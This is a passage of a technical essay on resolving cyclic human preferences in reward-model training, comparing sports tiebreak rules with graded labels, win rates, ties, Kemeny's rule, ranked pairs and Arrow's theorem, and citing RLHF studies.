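Football ranks teams that are level on points by the size of their wins. In preference data, one such margin is the share of annotators who prefer an answer, which Bradley–Terry training already uses. Another is how strongly each annotator prefers it, which win-or-lose labels don't record. An annotator who slightly prefers A to B and one who finds B useless both record a win for A. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that such labels are not in general enough to recover the annotators' average rewards, even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited data.

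Grades supply some of the missing information. Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chatbot chose one of four, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used them to train its reward models. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and call the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score the lead. The ordinary training loss for a label is −log σ(lead). Meta subtracted a margin m that grew with the grade:

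loss = −log σ(lead − m).

In an example from Lambert's textbook, an annotator rates one answer 5 and the other 2, so the margin m is 3. If the reward model scores the better answer two points higher, the ordinary loss is 0.13. Subtracting the margin from that lead gives −1, which raises the loss to 1.31. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the annotator saw a large difference.

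Margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades raised accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but raised overall accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because the improvement shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Other developers kept the grades but used them to weight the loss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied the loss by the grade, so that one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Their reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, while models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%. The reward model INF-ORM used weights of 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*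 (2026) uses the same weights as INF-ORM.

In a cycle, these choices can decide the winner. Suppose that in the standard example every annotator who prefers C to A calls C "better", and that all the other labels are "slightly better". With 100 labels per pair, the resulting order depends on how training uses the grades:

| Use of the grades | Order |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | B, A, C |
| Margins of 1 and 2, as in Llama 2 | B, A, C |
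| Weights of 1 and 2, as in HelpSteer2-Preference | B, C, A |
| Weights of 1 and 3, as in INF-ORM | C, B, A |

C wins only if someone decides that "better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". Margins have less effect than weights. When two answers have equal scores, doubling a label's weight doubles how strongly it pushes the scores apart, while raising its margin from 1 to 2 makes the push only 1.2 times as strong.

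One annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", whereas a football goal counts the same in every match. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on the direction and strength of their preferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.489 for the raw labels and rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs where even those were far apart.

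For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger successor dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired one company for the English and coding tasks and another for the multilingual ones. The first company's ratings clustered around "better" in either direction, and the second's around no preference. The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the answers more alike. If the companies grade differently, multiplying the loss by the grade gives one company's annotators more weight than the other's.

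In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn a set of thresholds along with the scores instead of choosing the numbers by hand. The most likely grade is the top one when the lead is above the highest threshold, the next one down when it is between the two highest, and "about equal" when it is in a band around zero. On unseen HelpSteer2 pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The older losses reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%, even with thresholds fitted afterwards. The advantage was less consistent on ordinary accuracy, where the best version of the method had the highest average in seven of twelve combinations of benchmark, dataset and base model.

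However, the method applies the same thresholds to all annotators, so it does not correct for one who grades more generously than the rest. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces grades with judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. If one person judges all three preferences in a cycle, no shared scale is needed, though these judgments could themselves form a cycle.

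Weighting comparisons by grade will break almost any cycle, because the weighted totals are rarely equal. It favours answers that some people like very much over answers that more people like a little. A developer may want that, but an annotator who knows the rule can gain influence by always writing "much better".

### Extra answers

Results against the rest of the field correspond to win rates against other answers to the same prompt. With 100 labels per pair, A, B and C have 105, 110 and 85 wins in the standard example. Each row below adds a different fourth answer and compares it 100 times with each of the three:

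| Fourth answer | A beats it | B beats it | C beats it | Total wins for A, B, C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 60% | 60% | 185, 170, 145 | A |
| E | 60% | 60% | 90% | 165, 170, 175 | C |
| F | 70% | 70% | 70% | 175, 180, 155 | B |

The choice of fourth answer determines which of the original three wins, even though the fourth answer never comes first and no annotator changes their mind about A, B and C. Annotators who each rank all four answers consistently could still produce any of the three rows.

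In sport, the organisers publish the list of entrants, and everyone in a group faces the same opponents. In preference data, the answers being compared are usually whatever a language model wrote. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies datasets built by sampling N answers and picking out the best. The gap that training learns between two answers grows with N, and it grows faster when more of the sampled answers fall between them in quality. The paper suggests that developers can use this effect by choosing which model to sample from or by filtering the answers first. Its analysis assumes an underlying ranking. In a cycle, the same choices would let a developer determine the winner, perhaps without noticing.

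Near-copies make the field especially misleading, as in the earlier example where a second version of B moved A into first place. In a cycle, copies of one answer help the answer that beats it. If the language model wrote five paraphrases of A, and annotators split evenly between A and its copies, C would finish first with 360 wins to A's 355 and B's 310.

A developer could make the rule fairer by choosing all the extra answers before labelling starts and removing near-copies. The best extra answers are probably those that users would otherwise receive, such as the current model's. The win rate against them then measures how often the new answer would be an improvement. It doesn't show which of A, B and C is best by any other standard, and each extra answer adds three more pairs to label.

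### Fresh labels

A replay corresponds to collecting the labels again, from the same or new annotators. As the repetition test showed, this removes cycles that come from noise and confirms the others. A developer who collected one label per pair in the standard example, and started again whenever the labels formed a cycle, would soon get a ranking. A would come first about 38% of the time, B 39% and C 23%, so chance would in effect decide the ranking.

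Quality control can make a real cycle look stronger. For both HelpSteer datasets, the researchers collected three to five labels per pair, averaged the three most similar ones and rounded the result. They did not train on pairs that rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples in HelpSteer2-Preference. If three annotators all answer "slightly better" but split two to one on the direction, the average of a third of a point rounds to zero, so the filter keeps only unanimous verdicts. In the standard example, it would keep about 28% of the verdicts on A and B, 37% on B and C, and 26% on C and A. The winning shares among those verdicts would rise from 60%, 70% and 55% to 77%, 93% and 65%.

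Adding a few annotators to each comparison changes little. When Meta compared Llama 2 with other chatbots, three people rated each pair of answers, and *Llama 2* reports that using five had no significant effect on the results. This finding is reasonable for an average over thousands of prompts, but confirming the 55% preference in a cycle on a single prompt takes about 270 labels.

A replay can add new information if it changes the question. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels cannot identify the different types of annotator in a population, whereas rankings of three or more answers can. The two populations below produce exactly the same pairwise results, those of the standard example:

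| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% | 45% |
| B, C, A | 25% | 25% |
| C, A, B | 30% | 15% |
| B, A, C | 15% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 15% |

B is the most common favourite in the first population, with 40%, while A is the most common in the second, with 45%. No number of pairwise labels would reveal this difference, but asking each annotator for a full ranking would. The developer would still have to decide whether being the most common favourite should matter more than being widely acceptable.

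### Written principles and rubrics

Football turns to disciplinary records and world rankings when results cannot separate the teams. The equivalent for answers is a criterion from outside the comparisons. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward model quality, gave its annotators a list of priorities:

1. A harmless answer is better than a harmful one.
2. If both answers are harmful, the less harmful one is better.
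3. If both are harmless, the more helpful one is better.

Such a list settles a cycle when the answers differ on the first criterion. If only C is harmful, it comes last, and A finishes first because it beats B. If only A is harmful, B wins, and if only B is harmful, C wins. But if all three are harmless, annotators must go back to comparing helpfulness, which may have caused the cycle.

The wording of a rule can also create a cycle. For example, "Prefer the shorter of two answers that are about equally helpful" can do so in the same way as Tversky's lotteries, because it ignores small differences in helpfulness but not larger ones.

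A rule that scores each answer separately cannot produce a cycle. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. *Llama 2* describes a rule that used an answer's safety score if the prompt was risky or that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. This put safety first, but the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers. Of the answers it flagged, 89% were unsafe.

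Rubrics, which award points on several criteria, also give every answer a single total, and the weights on the criteria act as the tiebreak. Suppose three answers rank ABC on accuracy, BCA on clarity and CAB on brevity, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. With equal weights, each answer totals six points. Doubling the weight on accuracy makes A the winner, doubling it on clarity makes B the winner, and doubling it on brevity makes C the winner. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has to decide which quality matters most.

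An expert ruling helps most when the cycle comes from a mistake. If C beats A only because annotators missed a wrong date in C, a fact-checker can correct that comparison and restore the true order. If annotators simply have different tastes, an expert adds one more opinion, and the developer needs a reason to give it more weight than the others.

Even openly chosen criteria have side effects. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style. A reward model trained only on their labels did poorly on coding benchmarks, choosing the correct solution 54.8% of the time on one of them. The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks rewarding only correctness. Anyone who disagrees with the emphasis on comments can find the instruction and change it.

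Criteria that slip in unnoticed are harder to correct. The same researchers tested their English reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the incorrect one was longer. The model trained on the multilingual labels fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models also slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from. Nobody would propose an answer's length or source model as a tiebreak between good answers, but either can decide the ranking within a cycle when the labels leave the scores nearly equal.

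A written criterion is fairest when the developer sets it before seeing which answers it would help. Otherwise the developer can pick a winner and then find a principle to justify it. Sports organizers prevent this by publishing their tiebreak rules in advance.

### Ties and equal scores

In sports, tied teams can share a title. Similarly, annotators can label two answers as equally good, or the developer can give all the answers in a cycle the same score.

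Many preference datasets don't let annotators record a tie. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed that option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. They then discarded the pairs whose ratings averaged to zero, which were the closest to ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) trains on tie labels but lists the lack of human-labelled data with ties as a limitation. Yet close calls are common. Ties made up 31% of the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, and Meta's annotators chose "negligibly better / unsure" more often as Llama 2 improved.

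Bradley–Terry models can accommodate ties. In a version that Roger Davidson published in 1970, the three possible results of comparing A with B have probabilities in the following proportions:

- A wins: exp(rA)
- B wins: exp(rB)
- tie: ν × exp((rA + rB)/2)

The probability of each result is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. A higher ν makes ties more common, and ν = 0 gives the ordinary model without ties. With ν = 1 and equal scores, each result has a probability of one third. If A leads by two points, it wins 67% of the time, ties 24% and loses 9%. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a later extension that also gives the answer shown first a bonus or penalty, so that the order does not distort the scores.

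An older model, by Rao and Kupper (1967), assumes that judges cannot tell two answers apart when their scores are too close. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this with a threshold η on the score difference. The probability that A beats B is σ(rA − rB − η), and the probability of a tie is what remains after wins and losses. The loss for a decisive label is then the same as Llama 2's margin loss with m = η. Using one fixed margin for every label therefore amounts to assuming that some comparisons are ties and then leaving those ties out of the data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both models to DPO, so that training moves scores apart for pairs labelled as wins and closer together for pairs labelled as ties.

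However, tie labels do not resolve a cycle. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that fitting Davidson's model makes each entrant's predicted points equal its actual points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. If half the labels in the standard example turned into ties at random, A would have 102.5 points, B 105 and C 92.5, so the order would still be B, A, C. A tie label records that one person finds two answers equal, whereas a cycle can occur when everyone has firm preferences but the combined preferences give no consistent order.

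Only the developer can therefore award first place jointly to every answer in the cycle, and the developer must first know that the cycle exists. Giving A, B and C equal scores loses little accuracy, because the standard example's trained scores improve on guessing by only about 0.011 bits per label. With equal scores, the policy keeps the reference model's mixture of the three answers instead of turning B's tiny lead into a large one. First place is also easier to share here than in most tournaments, because a language model can give different answers on different occasions.

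The Ties part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark tests equal treatment of correct answers, using 102 prompts that each have many, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two checks. Every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.9, "blue" 2.8 and "brown" 1.0. It passes both checks, because "brown" is 1.8 points below the lowest correct answer, while the correct answers span only 0.2. With scores of 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.8, it would pass the first check and fail the second. Reinforcement learning would then do more to make the policy produce "red" than to stop it producing "brown".

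A reward model built on the small Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4% on Ties when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0% on another and 87.6% on the two combined. AI judges that rated answers from 1 to 10 often gave several answers the same rating even when only one was correct. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests rubric-based judging on the same benchmark, leaves out the Ties prompts because in its setting each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

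The Ties part does not test for cycles, because every colour of the rainbow is equally correct and no annotator has to compare "red" with "green". Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, nevertheless cite their Ties results as evidence that their reward model, which has a separate component for cycles, handles complex preferences better. Their best version scored 74.51% (76 prompts), compared with 73.53% (75 prompts) for a Bradley–Terry model built on the same language model. With a smaller language model, the difference was two prompts.

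### The rules compared

| Sporting rule | Counterpart in preference data | Information needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head results | Labels among the tied answers | None beyond the cycle | Cannot settle a cycle |
| Margins of victory | Graded preferences | Strength of preference on a scale that annotators share | Usually settles it in favour of strongly held preferences, but the order can depend on arbitrary weights |
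| Results against the field | Win rates against extra answers | Labels against a set of answers fixed in advance | Usually settles it, but the choice of extra answers can decide the winner |
| Replay | Fresh labels or more annotators | Independent labels for every pair | Removes noise and leaves a real cycle in place |
| Conduct scores and rankings | Written principles, rubrics and expert rulings | A criterion chosen before labelling | Settles it if the answers differ on the criterion; the best choice when one answer has to win |
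| Shared title | Equal scores for the answers in the cycle | Evidence that the cycle is real | Leaves it unsettled; the best choice when the model can give any of the answers |

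## Overruling a comparison when there may be no true order

Sports tiebreaks accept every result in a cycle and look for other evidence to separate the entrants. In another approach, voting theorists overrule one of the results so that the rest form an order. In the standard example, overruling the 55% majority for C over A leaves A ahead of B and B ahead of C. A then comes first, whereas Bradley–Terry training puts B first.

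### Choosing the link to drop

Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. With 100 labels per pair, the six possible orders in the standard example compare as follows:

| Order | Labels contradicted | Majorities overruled |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 125 | C over A |
| B, C, A | 135 | A over B |
| B, A, C | 145 | A over B, C over A |
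| C, A, B | 155 | B over C |
| A, C, B | 165 | B over C, C over A |
| C, B, A | 175 | A over B, B over C |

No order agrees with all three majorities, but one that did would still contradict the 40 + 30 + 45 = 115 labels on the losing sides. Each overruled majority adds its margin to that total: 10 for C over A, 20 for A over B and 40 for B over C. Kemeny's rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest labels, so it overrules the majorities with the smallest total margin.

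Computer scientists treat this as a graph problem, with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and a minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set, measured by number of arrows or total weight. In the standard example, counting arrows doesn't determine which one to remove, because removing any of the three breaks the cycle. If the arrows are weighted by margin, the minimum set contains only the arrow from C to A.

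Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. In the standard example, it keeps B over C, then A over B, and drops C over A.

With three answers in a cycle, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both overrule the narrowest majority, but with four answers, one method can rank first the answer that the other ranks last. Suppose B beats C and D 70% of the time each, C beats D 65%, A beats B 56%, and C and D each beat A 55%. Ranked pairs accepts the first four majorities and rejects the last two, so A comes first. Kemeny's rule overrules only A's win over B, because its 12-point margin is smaller than the combined 20-point margin of C's and D's wins over A, so B comes first and A comes last.

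*Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding Kemeny's order is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. This hardly matters for a handful of answers to one prompt, because ten answers have about 3.6 million possible orders and a computer can check them all. Thirty chatbots on a leaderboard have about 10³² possible orders, so researchers use approximations.

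Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, cite a proof that sorting entrants by their total losses contradicts at most five times as many labels as the best order does. When every pair has the same number of labels, sorting by losses is the Borda count, which gives the same order as Bradley–Terry training, the usual method for reward models. In the standard example, sorting by losses contradicts 145 labels, compared with 125 for the best order, and picks a different winner.

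### Cleaning labels from AI judges

Hu and colleagues, who found cycles in many of GPT-4o's judgments, use deletion to clean up the results. Their method adds up the preferences of several AI judges in one graph, removes a low-weight feedback arc set with a fast heuristic, and ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows. They tested it by having judges pick the best of ten answers to each question. The average scores on five benchmarks, which cover programming, mathematics and general questions, were as follows:

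| Judge | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2 7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| The three small judges combined | 54.87 | 56.05 |

Deletion raised every judge's score by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Combining the three small judges raised scores more, by about 2.5 points over their individual average before any deletion. The largest single gain from deletion was on HumanEval, where the answers chosen by Qwen2 72B went from 61% correct to 69%, or 13 more of the 164 problems. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the same judge gained only 0.13 points.

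The researchers also trained models on the answers their method selected. A reward model gave the resulting version of Llama 2 7B an average score of 67.17, compared with 66.14 after training on randomly chosen answers and 66.65 after training on the longest ones. Training on the longest answers therefore produced about half of the improvement. The test did not include a version of the method that left the cycles in, so it doesn't show how much removing them contributed.

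Nasipuri and colleagues apply deletion to human preferences. Their method keeps every unanimous preference, deletes enough of the other majority preferences to break the cycles, and fits a reward model to what is left. They used data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. On 500 of these topics, their reward model reversed 1.4% of the remaining comparisons, while a Bradley–Terry model with the same features reversed 17.5%. However, the researchers measured these rates on the comparisons they had used for fitting, and a deleted majority preference doesn't count as an error. The results therefore show that the method works as designed, but not that people would prefer the answers of a language model trained with it.

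### Condorcet's argument

Why should the narrowest majority be the one to give way? Condorcet thought of voting as a way to find the best option, with voters who sometimes make mistakes. According to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, his own procedure for breaking cycles gave consistent results only for three options. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, worked out what the idea implies in general. Applied to labels, it needs three assumptions:

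- The answers have a true order.
- Each label picks the better answer with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- The labels are independent of each other.

Suppose an order is true, and it agrees with a labels and contradicts d. The probability of getting exactly those labels is then pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ. Because a + d is the same for every order, each extra label that an order agrees with multiplies the probability by p/(1 − p), which is greater than one. The most likely order is therefore Kemeny's, which contradicts the fewest labels, and finding it doesn't require knowing p. In the standard example with 100 labels per pair and p = 0.6, the order A, B, C is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as B, C, A and about 3,300 times as likely as the Bradley–Terry order B, A, C.

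Bradley–Terry training also looks for the most likely explanation of the labels, but it assumes a different kind of error. In the Bradley–Terry model, annotators seldom confuse answers that are far apart in quality, whereas in Condorcet's model they confuse the best answer with the worst as often as they confuse answers next to each other in the ranking. Condorcet's assumption fits the standard example better, although it sounds less realistic. With the best value of p (58.3%), his model improves on guessing by 0.020 bits per label, compared with 0.011 for Bradley–Terry.

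Young also points out that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option. The chance that B is best is the combined chance of the two orders that start with B, and both fit the labels fairly well in the standard example. With 20 labels per pair, B is more likely than A to be the best answer if each label is right less than about 53.5% of the time, and A is more likely above that. So even if a true order exists, whether to follow Kemeny or Borda depends on how reliable the annotators are and whether the developer needs the whole order or only the winner.

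### When the majority is not mistaken

Every possible order of A, B and C contradicts at least one majority in the cycle. If the cycle persists as labels accumulate, annotators get at least one pair wrong more often than right, whichever order we assume is true, which violates the second assumption. If A, B, C were the true order and p were 60%, A would win about 60 of 100 comparisons with C. It would win 45 or fewer only about 0.2% of the time, and with 1,000 labels a 45% share would be practically impossible. Kemeny's order is still the most likely of the six because the other five fit the labels even worse.

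Condorcet's argument therefore supports deletion when a cycle comes from a small number of noisy labels, and in that case more labels would remove the cycle anyway. Hu and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method that has the same limit, because it assumes that each judge's results are a copy of a true graph without cycles, with each link reversed less than half the time. Under that assumption, the chance of failing to recover the true graph shrinks exponentially as judges are added. For ten fully ordered answers and judges who are right 60% of the time, their formula requires about 1,500 independent judges to guarantee a 95% chance of success. The number actually needed is lower, but the experiments combined only three judges. If judges tend to prefer C to A for a lasting reason, adding more judges confirms that preference, but the method still deletes the link.

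The effect of deleting a comparison from a lasting cycle depends on what caused the cycle. When the cause is disagreement, the 55% who prefer C to A have not misread anything and would give the same label again. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues object to treating such labels as noisy readings of a common truth, because people can legitimately differ in their values and priorities. Calling the 55% mistaken would require some standard other than their preferences.

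When an annotator uses different criteria for different comparisons, deleting one comparison can remove a whole criterion from the ranking. The annotator in the earlier example preferred A to B and B to C for the better writing, but C to A because C had two fewer errors. If C over A is the weakest link, deleting it discards the only comparison decided by errors and ranks the answer with the most errors first.

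Of the lasting causes of cycles, only uneven attention leaves a true order to recover. In the earlier example, annotators overlooked a wrong date in C and preferred it to A 55% of the time because of its neat layout. Deletion corrects that mistake, but only because the mistaken majority is the narrowest. If the layout had been attractive enough for C to win 75% of the time, deletion would have dropped A's 60% win over B instead, giving the order B, C, A, with the best answer last.

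### Arrow's theorem

Without a true order, a rule can still be judged by its properties. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, contrasts Condorcet's view of voting, as a way to pool information, with that of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who treated it as a way to combine different preferences and values. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

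- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Deciding each pair by majority vote meets all three conditions, but it can't produce a ranking when there is a cycle. Kemeny's rule and the Borda count always produce one, but both violate independence. If A and C were the only answers, C would win with 55%, but Kemeny's rule puts A above C once B is included. The Borda count puts B above A only because C is included and B beats it by a wide margin.

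Whether that is a flaw depends on which view of voting applies. If there is a true order, A's win over B and B's win over C are evidence that A is better than C, and ignoring them would be foolish. If people simply want different things, it is hard to explain to the 55% who prefer C to A why B's popularity should count against their preference.

Young shows that variations of Arrow's conditions can also justify Kemeny's rule, without assuming a true order. The main change weakens independence to require only that the order of the remaining options stay the same if the first or last option drops out. The order A, B, C passes, because A still beats B without C, and B still beats C without A. The Bradley–Terry order B, A, C fails, because A moves ahead of B without C. This is probably the best argument for Kemeny's rule when annotators disagree, though it shows only that the rule is stable in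 this one way.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen's theorem concerns rules that give at least two people the final say on some choice each, such as a personal matter. He proved that no rule can do this for every set of preferences and also always respect unanimous preferences. Neither theorem rules out useful reward models, since a rule may work well on the preferences that actually occur. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that RLHF differs from the voting problems these theorems were written for, which affects how to interpret the results.

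### Axioms for reward models

One difference is that a reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen. Ge and colleagues therefore study models that compute each score as a weighted sum of an answer's features. They test two axioms, meaning properties that any acceptable rule should have:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
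- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some order agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce that order, it does so.

Their theorem on unanimous preferences also covers majority consistency. Training can violate both axioms with any loss function from a broad class that includes Bradley–Terry, even when annotators rank every answer and all pairs count equally. Their example has three answers and a near-copy of each. A majority and a minority rank the three in opposite orders, but everyone prefers one of the near-copies to its original. The difference between that near-copy and its original is too small to affect the weights much. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but it can be corrected and the result stands.

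*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows the mechanism with a single annotator. Suppose the annotator cares ten times as much about accuracy as about detail. Answer X is one unit more detailed than Y and equally accurate, while Z is 0.01 units less detailed than Y and 0.01 units more accurate. The annotator ranks them X, Z, Y. If the total size of the weights is limited, training puts nearly all of it on detail, because detail accounts for the large difference between X and Y. The trained model then scores Y above Z. When several annotators disagree, their conflicting labels limit the weights in a similar way.

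More flexible models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that scores given by polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both axioms, and that small neural networks of any fixed width can violate Pareto optimality, but polynomials of higher degree need larger counterexamples. Choosing the comparisons carefully can help. Under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum models satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Even then, these models can contradict the majorities.

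Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. Among the answers the model can place next without contradicting a unanimous preference, it picks the one with the most pairwise wins. In the standard example, though, all three answers have one win each, and the rule breaks such ties arbitrarily. The axioms don't rule out any of the six possible orders, because no pair is unanimous and no order agrees with every majority. These results are a serious criticism of reward-model training when a majority order exists, but they don't help decide which link of a cycle to drop.

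Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates such basic axioms. They point out that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. If every pair of answers has exactly one label and each answer has its own adjustable score, Bradley–Terry training orders the answers by their number of wins. An answer that wins all its comparisons comes first, and if the labels form a ranking, training reproduces it. When pairs have several labels, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before training. As shown earlier, this leaves a three-answer cycle tied.

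However, a single label may not match what most annotators prefer. In the earlier case, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the majority prefers A to either rival. With one label per pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 35% of the time. Training is then consistent with the labels it received, but not reliably with the majority's preferences. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency "largely incidental", since it results from saving on labels.

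*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* also defends RLHF, but judges it by how useful the trained model is on average across users with different preferences. The trained model can be nearly as useful as the best possible one if the answers in the training data come from the same distribution as the model's own answers before RLHF. A mismatch between the two distributions causes only a moderate loss unless it is extreme. These results are consistent with the violations of the axioms, because a rule can overrule a narrow majority without making people much worse off on average. They also suggest that the choice of which link in a cycle to drop often affects average usefulness less than it affects whose preferences prevail.

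### Does sport have a true order?

One plausible view is that sports tiebreaks are legitimate because one team really is the best, whereas answers to a prompt may have no best. On this view, match results are evidence of strength, and a tiebreak rule estimates which of the tied teams is stronger. Ratings such as Elo also treat match results as evidence of strength, and they do predict results.

But organisers do not treat championships as estimates. If they did, they would use all the evidence they have, including results from previous years. FIFA's world ranking would be among the first tiebreakers at the World Cup instead of the last, and drawing lots would make no sense. In 1954 Hungary beat West Germany 8–3 in the group stage of the World Cup and lost to them 3–2 in the final. The two matches together suggest that Hungary was stronger, but West Germany were the champions because the title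 goes to the winner of the final.

The alternative view is that the champion is whoever wins under the rules. If the tiebreaker had been fewest goals conceded, Norway would have won its 1994 group instead of Mexico, and on this view neither result would have been wrong. Strength still matters when designing a competition, since few people would value a title that weak teams won as often as strong ones. But strength can't settle a cycle that comes from how the teams match up, because with the win probabilities in the standard example, none of the three teams would be the strongest.

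This second view fits sporting practice better, so having a true order is not what sets sport apart. Sports tiebreaks have authority because teams enter the competition under rules they know in advance, and because there is only one trophy or one place in the next round to award. The teams' agreement is partly a formality, since a country that dislikes FIFA's rules has no other World Cup to enter. But most of the criteria treat all teams alike, and no one can tell before the first match which teams they will favour.

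### Who agreed to the rule?

Annotators agree to do a job. They receive instructions about what makes a good answer, but usually aren't told how the developer will combine their labels with those of others. They are closer to referees than to teams, since the answers are what compete. Their agreement could cover how the developer uses their work, but it can't bind the people who will later use the model.

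Users have more at stake and less say in the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from a small group of annotators to a wider population of users. Most users never see the comparisons and cannot know that a majority preferred a different answer. They do have options that a football team lacks, such as asking the model for a different kind of answer or switching to a competitor. But using a product is weak evidence that someone accepts a rule they have never heard of.

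Like tournament organisers, developers choose the rule, because choosing a training loss also means choosing a voting rule, as *Differential Voting* (2026) explains. If developers published the rule before collecting any labels, annotators and users could object before anyone knew which answers would benefit, though this would not mean they had consented to it.

One way to choose a rule without assuming a true order is to ask which rule people might accept if they didn't know which side of a cycle they would be on. In the first of the two populations described earlier that produce the standard example, Kemeny's order (A, B, C) matches more judgments than the Bradley–Terry order (B, A, C). The 30% who rank the answers C, A, B disagree with the Bradley–Terry order on every pair, whereas everyone agrees with Kemeny's on at least one. This is a reasonable case for Kemeny's rule, but it counts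 all pairs equally, and a language model's users mostly see the top answer. B is the favourite of 40% of this population and A of only 30%, so people who cared mainly about getting their first choice might prefer to see B on top.

A single winner is also less necessary here than in sport, because a tournament has only one trophy to award, while a language model can vary its answers. The need for one comes only from the developer's choice to give each answer a single score. Halpern and colleagues observe that any method that settles on a single answer has to break the cycle somewhere, and when A wins, 55% of people would still rather have C.

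## Methods that keep the cycle instead of breaking it

A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent a cycle. To keep the cycle, a developer needs a preference model that can represent it and a way to train the policy on that model's predictions without first turning them into a ranking.

### Networks that read both answers

The most direct approach is a network that reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts which answer annotators prefer. It predicts each pair separately, so it can give 60%, 70% and 55% around the cycle in the standard example. One such network reads a text and two summaries, then outputs 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary.

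Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that when a network reads two answers together, their order affects its prediction, even if developers shuffle the order during training. The network might give A a 62% chance of beating B when A comes first, but only 58% when B comes first. Averaging the two gives 60%, but requires running the network twice.

The other drawback is that comparing pairs takes more computation. A reward model needs 100 runs to score 100 answers, whereas a network that reads pairs needs 4,950 runs to compare them all, or 9,900 if it reads each pair in both orders.

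### Vectors in place of scores

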